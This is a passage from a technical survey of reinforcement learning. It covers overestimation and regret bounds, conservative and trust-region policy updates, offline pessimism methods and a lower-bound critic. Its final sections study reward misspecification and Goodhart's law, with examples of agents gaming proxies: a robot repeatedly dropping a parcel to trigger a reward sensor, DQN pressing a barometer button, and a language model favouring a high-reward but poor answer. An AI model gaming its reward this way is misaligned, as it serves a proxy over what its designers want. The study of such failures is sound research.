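Singh and Yee's bound treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, separate them. Their theorem covers any choice made by maximising a proxy. Let f(x) be the true value of an option x and f̂(x) its estimated value. Let x* be the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then the regret, f(x*) − f(x̂), is at most

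minₓ {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + maxₓ [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The first part is the minimum, over all options, of an option's shortfall from the best plus the amount by which the proxy underestimates it. One good option that the proxy doesn't underestimate by much is enough to keep this part small. The second part is the largest overestimate among all the options, so badly overestimating just one option can make it large.

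For the proof, take any option x and split the regret into three differences:

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The middle difference cannot be positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate. The last difference is the overestimate of the chosen option, which is no greater than the largest overestimate of any option. The inequality holds for every x, including the one that makes the first difference smallest.

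If x = x̂, the middle difference is zero and the equation becomes the identity that Berman and colleagues use to connect disappointment and regret. The theorem changes this identity only by replacing the chosen option's disappointment with the largest overestimate of any option. The theorem is exact whenever the chosen option is the most overestimated one.

Suppose an agent correctly values a familiar policy at 0.9 but values a poor policy at 1.1 when it is worth only 0.1. The agent chooses the poor policy, so its regret is 0.8. The first part of the theorem's bound is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and the second is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. They sum to 0.8, which equals the regret.

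An underestimate of the same size can do much less harm. If the agent values the poor policy correctly but values an excellent policy worth 1.0 at 0, it chooses the well-known policy and has a regret of 0.1. Underestimation causes a large regret only when it affects every good option. If the agent had only the well-known policy and the poor one, and valued the well-known policy at 0.05, it would choose the poor one and again have a regret of 0.8.

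An error that all options share also cancels out of the theorem's bound. If every estimate is exactly 10 too high, the first part falls by 10 and the second rises by 10, so the bound is zero. Singh and Yee's bound would include the full error of 10.

In offline reinforcement learning, the options are whole policies and the proxy is the return that the agent estimates from its data. Buckman and colleagues call an agent naive if it treats the dataset as a fully accurate picture of its environment. Such an agent is guaranteed a small regret only if the data are sufficient to estimate the value of every policy accurately, including the bad ones. Expert demonstrations satisfy the first part of the theorem by showing one good policy clearly, but they do little for the second part, which pessimistic algorithms aim to reduce by lowering uncertain estimates.

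### How close real tasks come to the worst case

Buckman and colleagues argue that naive agents will typically do about as badly on real tasks as the bound allows, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there is too little data to evaluate most of them. Some bad policies will therefore have greatly inflated estimates, and the agent will probably choose one of them.

In one illustration, an agent chooses among 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others with probability 0.01. The data contain 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. The first action's average reward is almost certain to be below 1, while the probability that at least one of the other 999 actions has an average of 1 is 0.99996. A naive agent, which picks the action with the highest average,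 therefore almost always chooses a bad one. Its regret is then 0.98, where the maximum possible is 1.

Choosing among policies is only partly like this example, because policies share many of their errors. A grid of 64 squares with four actions each has 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but all their estimated values depend on data about the same 256 pairs of square and action. Two policies that differ in one square share most of their errors, whereas each of the 1,000 actions has its own error. This sharing weakens the effect but does not remove it, because the agent can still pick a favourable error in each square.

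The experiments by Buckman and colleagues also show that the outcome depends heavily on the data. They used a grid of this size and four simplified Atari games, with behaviour policies ranging from near-optimal to random. In the games, naive agents did poorly on data from a near-optimal policy but well on fully exploratory data. In one game, Freeway, the naive agent was nearly optimal when the behaviour policy mixed good and random actions, while the pessimistic agent did barely better than imitation. These results fit the theorem, which concerns how well the data cover the alternatives, but they don't support a general claim about real tasks.

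Buckman and colleagues also cite research on overestimation in deep reinforcement learning, including the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues. DQN overestimated values in those experiments but still came close to a human tester's score in the median game. That is far from the worst possible performance, although DQN could correct some errors with new data. The failure of Fujimoto and colleagues' agent on expert data is stronger support because that agent had only a fixed dataset.

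Poor fitting can also cause failures in such experiments. Buckman and colleagues report that their neural networks performed worse, and sometimes diverged, when training did not fit each set of targets closely enough. The networks needed about 250,000 training steps for each new set, whereas typical experiments use fewer than 10,000. Poor fitting could therefore account for some of the bad results that researchers attribute to overestimation.

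Game-playing programs suggest that a player can perform well despite large errors in its estimated value function. Bertsekas (2022), in *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control*, discusses AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and the earlier backgammon program TD-Gammon. AlphaZero's value network contains serious inaccuracies, but a player that searches many moves ahead and uses this network to rate the positions it reaches is much stronger than the trained policy network alone. TD-Gammon also benefits from looking ahead with its learned values.

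Bertsekas explains this by showing that a greedy step on a value function is a step of Newton's method for solving the equation that defines the optimal values. Newton's method converges very quickly near a solution, so a greedy policy can be much better than one would expect from the accuracy of its value function. The two buttons are an extreme case, where errors of 0.09 do not reduce performance at all.

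The worst-case bound reflects little of this benefit. Searching ℓ steps ahead with known rules reduces Singh and Yee's bound to 2γ^ℓε/(1 − γ), since each extra step multiplies the largest error by γ. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, searching ten steps ahead instead of one lowers the bound only from 19.8 to about 18.1.

These programs have two advantages over an offline agent. They know the exact rules, so they can search through the real consequences of moves before relying on an estimate, and they can generate as many new games as they need. The near-worst-case claim is most plausible for an agent with neither advantage, whose data cover one way of behaving in detail but contain little about many others.

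## Ways to limit the exploitation, and what each costs

An agent can change its policy in small steps, lower its value estimates where it has little data, or train its critic not to overestimate. All three make it harder for an overestimate to change the agent's behaviour, but they can also slow or prevent real improvements.

### Mixing in a little of the greedy policy

Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes the greedy policy π′ into the old policy π instead of replacing it:

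π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s)

At each decision, the agent follows the greedy policy π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. With α = 1, the step is certain to help only if π′ chooses well in every state. With a small α, π′ only has to choose well on average over the states that the old policy visits. Kakade and Langford measure this with the policy advantage, A, which averages the old policy's advantages over those states and the actions π′ chooses in them.

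Their theorem uses normalised values, which are returns multiplied by 1 − γ. It guarantees that the expected return rises by at least

α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

To find M, take the average advantage of π′'s choices in each state, ignore its sign and pick the largest.

The proof starts from the fact that the gain equals the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path. The old policy's own choices add nothing on average, so only the share α of actions that come from π′ contributes. With probability (1 − α)ᵗ, the agent has not yet followed π′ before step t, and its states are distributed as they were under the old policy. Otherwise it may have reached states where π′ chooses badly, and the average advantage there can be up to 2M lower. Summing these terms over all steps gives the theorem. Doubling a very small α roughly doubles the gain and quadruples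 the possible loss, so if A is positive, a small enough step improves the policy.

If R is the largest possible reward, a step of α = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). For γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.0025, so the agent follows the greedy policy in one decision out of 400. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Normalised values here lie between 0 and 1, so it would take 800 such gains to cover the whole range. If α is doubled to 0.005, this simplified version of the theorem guarantees no gain.

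Small steps reduce the loss from each update but do not correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the delivery robot always goes to the far office, worth 1.0, but its critic gives a higher estimate to the near office, worth 0.8. Mixing in a tenth of the greedy policy lowers the average return by 0.02 per run, compared with 0.2 for switching to it entirely. But if the critic never changes, after 22 such steps the robot goes to the near office about nine times in ten.

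Conservative policy iteration avoids this by estimating A from newly observed returns before each update. The critic's errors do not affect these returns, and the agent stops if the estimate is too small. In the robot's case A is negative, so the agent would reject the change. An offline agent cannot use this test because it cannot gather new returns.

The critic can also be less accurate than the worst-case bounds require. An average error of at most ε/2 over the old policy's states is enough to keep the greedy policy's A within ε of the highest possible. But this average uses the largest error among the actions in each state, so one badly overestimated action in a common state can still push it above ε/2.

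The algorithm needs at most 72R²/ε² rounds, or 7,200 for ε = 0.1 and R = 1. According to Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, the total data needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so reducing ε by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as much data. With their version, which reuses samples between rounds, the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as much.

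When the algorithm stops, no policy has an advantage of 2ε or more over the final one, averaged over the states that the final policy visits. An optimal policy may mostly visit other states, so its value can still be much higher. To bound the difference, take the ratio of how often the optimal policy visits each state to how often the final policy does. The difference can be as large as 2ε/(1 − γ) times the largest of these ratios. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a largest ratio of five allows a difference of 1, the whole range of values. Kakade and Langford therefore assume that the agent can start its runs from a wide spread of states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

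### What TRPO and PPO keep

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) apply the idea to neural networks. Like conservative policy iteration, they look for a new policy whose actions have high advantages in the states the old policy visited. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) warns that maximising this objective without a limit would change the policy far too much.

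TRPO's theory replaces the mixing fraction with a penalty on the KL divergence:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × maxₛ KL(π_old ‖ π_new)

Here J is the true expected return, C is a constant, and L is the return the new policy would have if it visited the same states as the old one. If the policy doesn't change, the right side equals the old return. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that maximising the right side therefore cannot lower the true return, and that the practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence.

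*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) also replaces the largest divergence in any state with the average over the states visited. It calls this a heuristic approximation and reports similar results with both measures in experiments. The average can stay low even when the policy changes greatly in a rarely visited state. Suppose one in 1,000 visited states is a storeroom, and the new policy raises the probability of one action there from 0.1 per cent to 99 per cent. The divergence in that state is about 4.6, but it adds only 0.0046 to the average, which is within a limit of 0.01. The harm is usually small at first, because a policy that has changed little elsewhere still seldom reaches the storeroom.

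Later theory partly justified using the average divergence. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, explains that worst-case terms are hard to use because an agent cannot estimate them efficiently, and derives an improvement guarantee from the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that a TRPO-style step can reduce performance by at most an amount that depends on the size of the step. Such a step can therefore still make the policy worse, though in practice it usually improves the policy.

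PPO has no explicit limit on the divergence. For each recorded action with estimated advantage Â, it maximises

min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)Â]

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − κ and 1 + κ. With κ = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.5 and a positive estimated advantage earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6. An overestimated action that starts at 0.001 would need 35 rounds of 20 per cent increases to pass 0.5. PPO collects new data in every round, so the agent has time to find out that the action is bad. The clip doesn't forbid larger changes, though. It only removes the incentive for them, and an update meant for one action can move others because they share a network.

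Both algorithms keep the conservative objective and the small steps but drop the separate test of the greedy policy and the conditions that make the guarantee strict. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the theory behind these algorithms assumes accurate values for essentially every state and action, whereas a network supplies only approximate values.

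Step limits are also used to train large language models. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from TRPO's bound to train them on answers that a program can check, and replaces the maximum over prompts with an average over a batch. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clip as an approximation to TRPO's limit that takes less computation. This is good evidence that step limits are practical for very large networks. It is weaker evidence of how they compare with the other remedies, because a language model trained this way keeps producing new answers to check and so receives corrections that an offline agent does not.

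### Penalties for uncertainty and for distance

An offline agent cannot collect new data, so Buckman and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means choosing the policy that would do best if the world were as bad as is plausible given the data. They analyse two penalties that make an agent behave this way.

The uncertainty penalty changes the equation for the estimated value of a policy π to

V̂(s) = E[r̂ + γV̂(s′)] − λu(s)

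The reward r̂ and the next state s′ follow the averages in the data, and the error in this one-step calculation will very probably not exceed u(s). The strength λ runs from 0, which gives a naive agent, to 1. Penalties build up along a path as errors do. In the 15-by-15 gridworld, a policy with an estimated reward of 0.3 on every step had an estimated value of 3. A penalty of 0.4 per step would lower that to −1.

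The penalty changes the regret bound that Buckman and colleagues derive from their theorem on proxies. Let D(π) be the amount by which π's true value falls short of the best policy's, and let U(π) be a limit on the error in its estimated value. With high probability, the regret is at most

min over π of [D(π) + (1 + λ)U(π)] + (1 − λ) × max over π of U(π)

For a naive agent, the last term is the uncertainty about the least-known policy, however bad that policy is. With full pessimism this term disappears, so the agent needs good data about only one good policy, but the uncertainty about that policy counts twice.

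Suppose that a well-known policy is 0.1 worse than the best and has an uncertainty of 0.05, while the least-known policy has an uncertainty of 1. Because of the well-known policy, the bound is at most 1.15 for a naive agent, 0.675 for λ = 0.5 and 0.2 for full pessimism. Buckman and colleagues add that the best λ generally lies between the naive and fully pessimistic extremes.

A pessimistic agent can miss good options. The earlier agent, with one action known to be worth 1 and ten rivals worth 0 whose estimates were noisy, chose wrongly 82 per cent of the time. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each noisy estimate, a rival's estimate has to exceed 3 to win, and the error rate falls to 1.3 per cent. But if a rival were really worth 3, the agent would now reject it half the time, compared with 2 per cent of the time without the penalty.

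The second penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the recorded behaviour. It subtracts

λ × TV(π, π_D)/(1 − γ)²

in each state, where π_D is the policy that matches the frequencies of actions in the data. TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that has to move from some actions to others to turn one policy into the other.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty is so strong that the agent only imitates the data for any λ of 0.01 or more. Moving 1 per cent of the probability in a state incurs a penalty of 100λ but can raise the value by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1.

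Buckman and colleagues show that the proximity penalty is an uncertainty penalty that treats any departure from the recorded behaviour as completely uncertain. If a dataset has a million records from one state and 1 per cent of them show a certain action, the agent has 10,000 examples of it. An ordinary uncertainty penalty would hardly affect the action, but a proximity penalty would still discourage the agent from taking it much more often than 1 per cent of the time. An agent trained with a proximity penalty might therefore not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

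In their gridworld, they first varied the behaviour policy while keeping the dataset at 2,000 recorded steps. They then increased the dataset from one step to 200,000, with half of the actions random. The results broadly matched the theory. The agent with the uncertainty penalty did best overall and approached the optimum as the data grew. The agent with the proximity penalty did better than imitation, but its performance roughly followed that of imitation.

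In the four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded steps each, the researchers could test only the proximity penalty because they had no usable measure of a neural network's uncertainty. The pessimistic agent copied a near-optimal policy well and improved somewhat on more exploratory ones, except in Freeway, where it barely beat imitation.

Tuning the strength of the penalty would help, but Buckman and colleagues note that this requires running policies in the environment, which the offline setting rules out. The penalties also complicate the improvement step. The policy with the best pessimistic value often mixes several actions, and taking the single highest-rated action in each state would not find such a policy.

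Pessimism might also help agents that gather their own data, because they train on a fixed set of stored experience between rounds of collection. Buckman and colleagues suggest that many deep reinforcement learning algorithms get worse when they train for too many steps per interaction because the extra steps bring the policy closer to what a naive offline agent would learn.

### How a network's uncertainty can mislead

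A common substitute for a true measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between several networks. Zhang and colleagues use two critics and compute a lower bound

(Q̂₁ + Q̂₂)/2 − β × |Q̂₁ − Q̂₂|/2

They set β to 1 in all their tests, which makes the lower bound equal to the smaller of the two estimates, as in TD3's targets. Their method adds a way to choose actions. It shifts the actor's action a limited distance in the direction that raises the lower bound fastest, and uses the shifted action to train both the critics and the actor. The permitted distance shrinks to zero during training. They report that the method improved two existing offline algorithms on the D4RL datasets.

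Comparing two critics still cannot reveal an error they share. If an action is worth 1 and the two estimates are 2.9 and 3.1, the lower bound is 2.9, and even β = 10 would lower it only to 2.

### BCQ, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning

Three widely used offline methods avoid measuring uncertainty and rely on the recorded actions instead. In its simplest form, BCQ, the algorithm from Fujimoto and colleagues, is Q-learning with a restricted maximum. The target considers only the actions that the data contain in the next state:

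r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), over actions a′ recorded in s′

In the two-room example, waiting is the only action in the data for room B, so the overestimated value of pressing the button there can't affect the agent's choice. The agent waits, returns to room A and earns the full 5.26.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic problem, a policy that uses only recorded transitions has no extrapolation error. The policy BCQ learns is then at least as good as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. The guarantee doesn't hold when outcomes are random, and a single lucky record then counts as support for an action. BCQ would still permit choosing the storeroom shelf whose value is overestimated from a few noisy records.

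For continuous actions, BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data, adjusts the generated actions slightly, and takes the one with the highest Q̂. The version for discrete actions permits only actions whose probability under an imitation model is a large enough fraction of the most likely action's probability. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, this version outperformed all the earlier algorithms tested on Atari data from a single behaviour policy.

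Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, permits every action but lowers the estimates of those with little support. It adds a term to the critic's loss:

λ[log Σₐ exp Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, a_D)]

where a_D is the action recorded in state s. The first part pushes down high estimates and the second raises the estimate for the recorded action. If the rest of the loss is half the squared error and the critic is a table, the estimate settles at its target minus

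λ[p(a)/π_D(a) − 1]

Here p(a) is the probability of the action under a policy proportional to exp Q̂, and π_D(a) is its share of the data. If p(a) is 0.5, the action's estimate falls by 49λ when it makes up 1 per cent of the data and rises by about 0.4λ when it makes up 80 per cent. The changes favour actions the data support, so the critic can still overestimate common actions. The estimate for a rare action falls by the same amount whether the action really is better or only looks better.

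Implicit Q-learning never evaluates the critic on unrecorded actions. It fits a state value V̂ to the estimates for recorded actions, using a squared error with a larger weight when Q̂ is above V̂ than when it is below, such as 0.9 and 0.1. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, equal weights would give V̂ = 0.5, but these weights give 0.9. As the larger weight approaches 1, V̂ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The critic then uses r + γV̂(s′) as its target, and the agent usually learns its policy by weighted imitation.

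The asymmetric error acts as a soft maximum over the recorded actions, so some of the optimizer's curse remains. Lowering the weight reduces the curse but also moves V̂ towards the value of average behaviour.

### A critic designed to stay below the truth

Reliable Policy Iteration, which Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues introduced in the paper on monotone and conservative policy iteration, changes the critic and keeps the greedy step. The paper first appeared in 2025 and reached its published form at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. Most critics try to bring each estimate close to its target. In Reliable Policy Iteration, no estimate may exceed its expected target:

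Q̂(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γE[Q̂(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the current policy's action in the next state. This must hold for every state and action, including those the policy never uses.

The constraint makes overestimation impossible. The estimate on the right obeys the same inequality, so its own reward and next estimate can take its place:

Q̂(s, a) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Q̂(s″, a″)]

Each repetition adds one more true reward and multiplies the remaining estimate by another γ. The estimate term shrinks to zero, leaving the true value on the right, so Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a). The proof of the policy improvement theorem uses the same kind of substitution, but this argument works for estimates from any approximator, provided they satisfy the constraint.

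A second constraint prevents any estimate from falling between rounds. The algorithm chooses the value function that satisfies both constraints and is farthest from the previous estimates, which raises the estimates as far as the approximator allows. It then switches to the greedy action in each state. Because that action has the highest estimate, the switch cannot lower the right side of the first constraint, so the estimates remain valid for the new policy.

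To begin, the algorithm needs estimates that already satisfy the first constraint. If no reward is negative, setting every estimate to 0 works.

The guarantee is that the estimates never fall from one round to the next and never exceed the true values. The true return can still drop, but never below the current estimates. A critic that never overestimates can also rank actions wrongly, as in the earlier example, where the robot's estimates were 0.7 for the far office and 0.8 for the near office. The proxy theorem limits the resulting regret to the amount by which the critic underestimates the best option, here 0.3.

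Eshwar and colleagues give an example of what the constraints prevent. In each of two states, an agent can stay for a reward of −1 or jump to a third state for a reward of −2. In the third state, it receives −10 on every step forever. With γ = 0.9, staying forever has a value of −10 and jumping has a value of −92. The approximator has one adjustable number, p. Its estimate is p for staying and 2p + 15 for both jumping and the third state.

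An agent that always stays has data only about staying. The best fit is p = −10, which is exactly right for every recorded action but estimates the value of jumping as −5. The greedy step then sends the agent to the third state.

In this example, Reliable Policy Iteration starts with p = −57.5, which gives −57.5 for staying and −100 for jumping. The algorithm is stuck there because the constraint for the third state prevents p from rising and the rule against falling estimates prevents it from dropping. Its estimates are far too low but in the right order.

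The paper describes such stagnation as a consequence of reliability, not a limitation. In this example it does no harm, because staying is already the best policy. But an agent that starts with a poor policy can also be stuck with it if its approximator allows no change.

A conservative version of greedy improvement, such as Kakade and Langford's, mixes only part of the greedy policy into the old one. In each round, it guarantees a lower bound on the new policy's true value relative to the old policy's estimated value. That estimate may be too low, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the true return rises.

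### Tests of the lower-bound critic

The exact algorithm requires the transition probabilities and must check the constraint for every state and action, so Eshwar and colleagues first tested it on small problems. In one, a shop chooses how many items to order. There were 2,500 combinations of stock and order size, and the approximator had only 75 random features. Over 100 runs, Reliable Policy Iteration ended with the best policies on average. Conservative policy iteration and a related method estimated the true returns much more closely but chose worse policies.

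For deep reinforcement learning, the constraint becomes a penalty on sampled transitions whose estimate exceeds its target. In the version for simulated robots, the penalty doubles when fewer than 75 per cent of recent samples satisfy the constraint and halves otherwise. Using a penalty makes the method easy to add to existing algorithms, but the proof no longer applies. The penalty allows some violations and doesn't apply to actions missing from the data.

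*Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested a practical version on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The table gives the discounted return, averaged over the last tenth of training and over ten runs, for networks with two layers of the stated size. The highest possible return is about 99.3.

| Algorithm | 8 units per layer | 32 units | 256 units |
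|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 42.4 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| Double DQN | 21.6 | 57.7 | 70.8 |
| PPO | 89.8 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| Reliable Policy Iteration | 85.4 | 99.0 | 98.9 |

DQN and Double DQN often estimated returns above the possible maximum. With the smallest networks, they first improved and then lost more than half of their peak performance. Reliable Policy Iteration kept its estimates below the true returns and maintained its performance, even though it also took fully greedy steps. PPO did about as well by limiting its steps, so on this task either keeping estimates below the true returns or limiting the steps was enough.

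On a second task, balancing a pendulum with continuous forces, overestimation did little harm. DDPG's critic often overestimated by a lot, yet DDPG's final score was at least 97.8 out of about 100 at every network size. TD3's estimates, like those of Reliable Policy Iteration, stayed below the true returns. Its final scores were all 100, but it learned more slowly. With 256 units per layer, TD3 first solved the task after about 31,000 steps on average, compared with 10,500 for Reliable Policy Iteration and 10,000 for DDPG. PPO did worst, with final scores between 59 and 88.

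The researchers also halved or doubled gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's mass, without retuning any algorithm. All the methods stayed fairly stable, so these changes showed little difference between them.

The 2026 version of the main paper adds tests on five simulated robots, with five training runs each. The lower-bound critic raised the final score from 200 to 320 on Walker2d and from 565 to 632 on HalfCheetah. On Ant the score rose from 183 to 208, but with a standard deviation of 74 between runs. The comparison used only DDPG, which has a single critic and no protection against overestimation. The pendulum results suggest that TD3 would have been a harder test, since taking the smaller of two critics' estimates also kept the estimates below the true returns there.

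## Wrong values, wrong rewards and the forms of Goodhart's law

In the examples so far, the delivery robot's rewards were right, but it misestimated how much reward an action would bring. An agent can also estimate every value perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the reward differs from what its designer wants, a problem called reward misspecification.

### Two errors and what corrects them

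Suppose the designer wants parcels delivered, but a sensor in the robot's tray gives a reward of 1 whenever a parcel leaves the tray. The robot can repeatedly drop the parcel on the lobby floor and pick it up again. It then receives a reward of 1 on every other step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. Delivering the parcel still gives a return of only 1.0, so a greedy robot with a perfect critic never delivers anything.

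Acting on the estimate can correct a wrong value but not a wrong reward. If the critic overestimates the value of the storeroom, visits that earn nothing will lower the estimate. If a wrong reward leads the critic to value dropping the parcel at 5.26, every further drop confirms that figure, and more experience only makes the robot better at the wrong task. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar distinction for trained systems in general, between failing to meet the training objective and meeting an objective that is only a proxy for the real goal.

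A critic trained on a misspecified reward can contain both errors. Let Q be a policy's action value under the reward the designer wants, and Q̃ its action value under the reward the agent receives. Then

Q̂ − Q = (Q̂ − Q̃) + (Q̃ − Q)

Experience of the received reward can reduce the value error, Q̂ − Q̃, but not the reward error, Q̃ − Q, which is the discounted sum of the differences between the two rewards along the policy's path.

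The two errors can also cancel. If the critic's initial estimate for the dropping trick is 0.5, the robot delivers the parcel. Once random exploration has corrected that estimate to 5.26, the robot switches to dropping and its true return falls from 1.0 to 0, so in this case a more accurate critic makes the robot perform worse. Pessimism doesn't prevent this once the data contain many drops, because little uncertainty remains to penalise.

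In practice, the distinction between wrong values and wrong rewards depends on what evidence the agent can get. An offline agent cannot correct its value errors by acting, and a fixed error enters its estimates exactly as an extra reward would. Some reward errors, however, can be corrected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a network fitted to human judgements. More judgements can correct errors caused by too little data, but not errors caused by the judges' biases. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how best to use a limited number of true labels to repair a proxy before optimising it.

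Limits on KL divergence serve different purposes for wrong values and wrong rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limits like TRPO's keep the estimated advantages reliable. In RLHF the advantages are accurate but the reward is not, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near the behaviour the reward model was trained on. TRPO measures each step from the latest policy, so many small steps can take the policy far from where it started, whereas the RLHF penalty always measures from the same base model.

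### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. In the paper's basic model, a regulator wants a high value of the goal G but can act only on a proxy M, so it permits only states where M exceeds some threshold. M can be either a critic or a reward, so the four forms apply to both value error and reward error.

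Regressional Goodhart, in which the measure equals the goal plus noise, is essentially the optimizer's curse. This model fits the example of ten noisy rivals to an action whose value is well known, and it fits the maximum in a single Q-learning update. It fits less well once the agent bootstraps, because it leaves out feedback from one estimate to another. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form of Goodhart's law unavoidable for any inexact measure. That is true of the raw score, but Bayesian shrinkage can remove the average bias if the prior is correct.

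In extremal Goodhart, the measure reaches its highest values in circumstances unlike those where people observed its relationship to the goal. The relationship they fitted may have been a simplification that held only near the data, or the relationship itself may change. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers from a language model:

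| Answer | Probability before optimisation | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88. But the rare answer C has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability, so average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4 if the model always answers C.

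Of the value errors, extrapolation error in offline learning is closest to this form, but the match is not exact because a critic can extrapolate badly without anything being extreme. In Fujimoto and colleagues' two-room example, the estimate of 5.26 for pressing the button was an ordinary value, correct in one room and wrong in the other.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship. For example, building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind there. In the most direct case, the regulator changes the measure itself, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. The robot that keeps emptying its tray manipulates its reward in the same way. This form applies to a critic only in special conditions. A correct action value doesn't confuse correlation with cause, because it measures what follows from *taking*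 the action. The confusion can arise when something the agent doesn't observe affects both its observations and its rewards.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Banks' response to British monetary policy in the 1970s is another example of adversarial Goodhart. An actor trained on a critic is a poor example, because in Manheim and Garrabrant's model the incentive is added to a goal the agent already has, and an actor trained only to raise Q̂ starts without one. An opponent who steers a game towards positions that a program's critic overrates would be a clearer example.

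### A barometer with a button

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) gives an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law in which the reward is correct. A dog must decide whether to wear its coat for a walk. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, is high or low with equal probability. High pressure brings sun and low pressure brings rain, each 90 per cent of the time. A barometer shows the pressure correctly 90 per cent of the time, but it has a button that sets the reading to high.

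The dog can leave with or without the coat, wait for a new reading, or press the button. Leaving without the coat in the sun gives a reward of 8, and leaving with it in the rain gives 4. The wrong choice in either weather gives -8, and each wait or press gives -1.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82 per cent, so leaving without the coat is worth 5.12 on average. After a press, the reading carries no information, and leaving without the coat is worth 0. But the dog sees only the current reading and weather, so it cannot tell a forced high reading from a genuine one. If it values every high reading at 5.12, then with Ashton's discount factor of 0.95, pressing seems to be worth −1 + 0.95 × 5.12 = 3.86. The table compares this estimate with the true values of the dog's options when the barometer reads low.

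| Choice at a low reading | True value | Apparent value if all high readings count as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with the coat | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Wait for a high reading | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Press the button, then leave without the coat | −1 | 3.86 |

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. DQN, which is off-policy, learned to press the button in every run, even after 100,000 episodes, and earned 2.05 on average. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learned to wait in every run after 20,000 episodes and earned 4.15. When Ashton let the agents see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs, so its difficulty came from the hidden cause rather than the task in general. In a variant where the pressure tended to persist, DQN again learned strategies that used the button in all ten runs.

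Ashton's suggested explanation is that DQN learns from stored experience that mixes genuine high readings with forced ones. This is plausible because pressing the button looks better than wearing the coat as long as fewer than about 42 per cent of the high readings in the training data are forced. A2C learns only from experience generated by its current policy, so if that policy often presses the button, A2C soon learns from the poor results. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and the two algorithms differ in several other ways.

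DQN kept collecting data under a correct reward, but the data did not reveal its value error. Experience can reveal such an error only if the agent observes enough to tell the relevant cases apart, and here a record of the last action would have been enough. Ashton accepts that adding such a history might solve the problem, but doubts that it would work in real tasks, where hidden influences can last arbitrarily long.

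### Why a wrong reward can help at first

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a wrong reward often raises the true return before lowering it. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and each reward function defines a direction through it.

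Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true return while the policy is inside the solid. Once the policy reaches a wall, it can only slide along that wall, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

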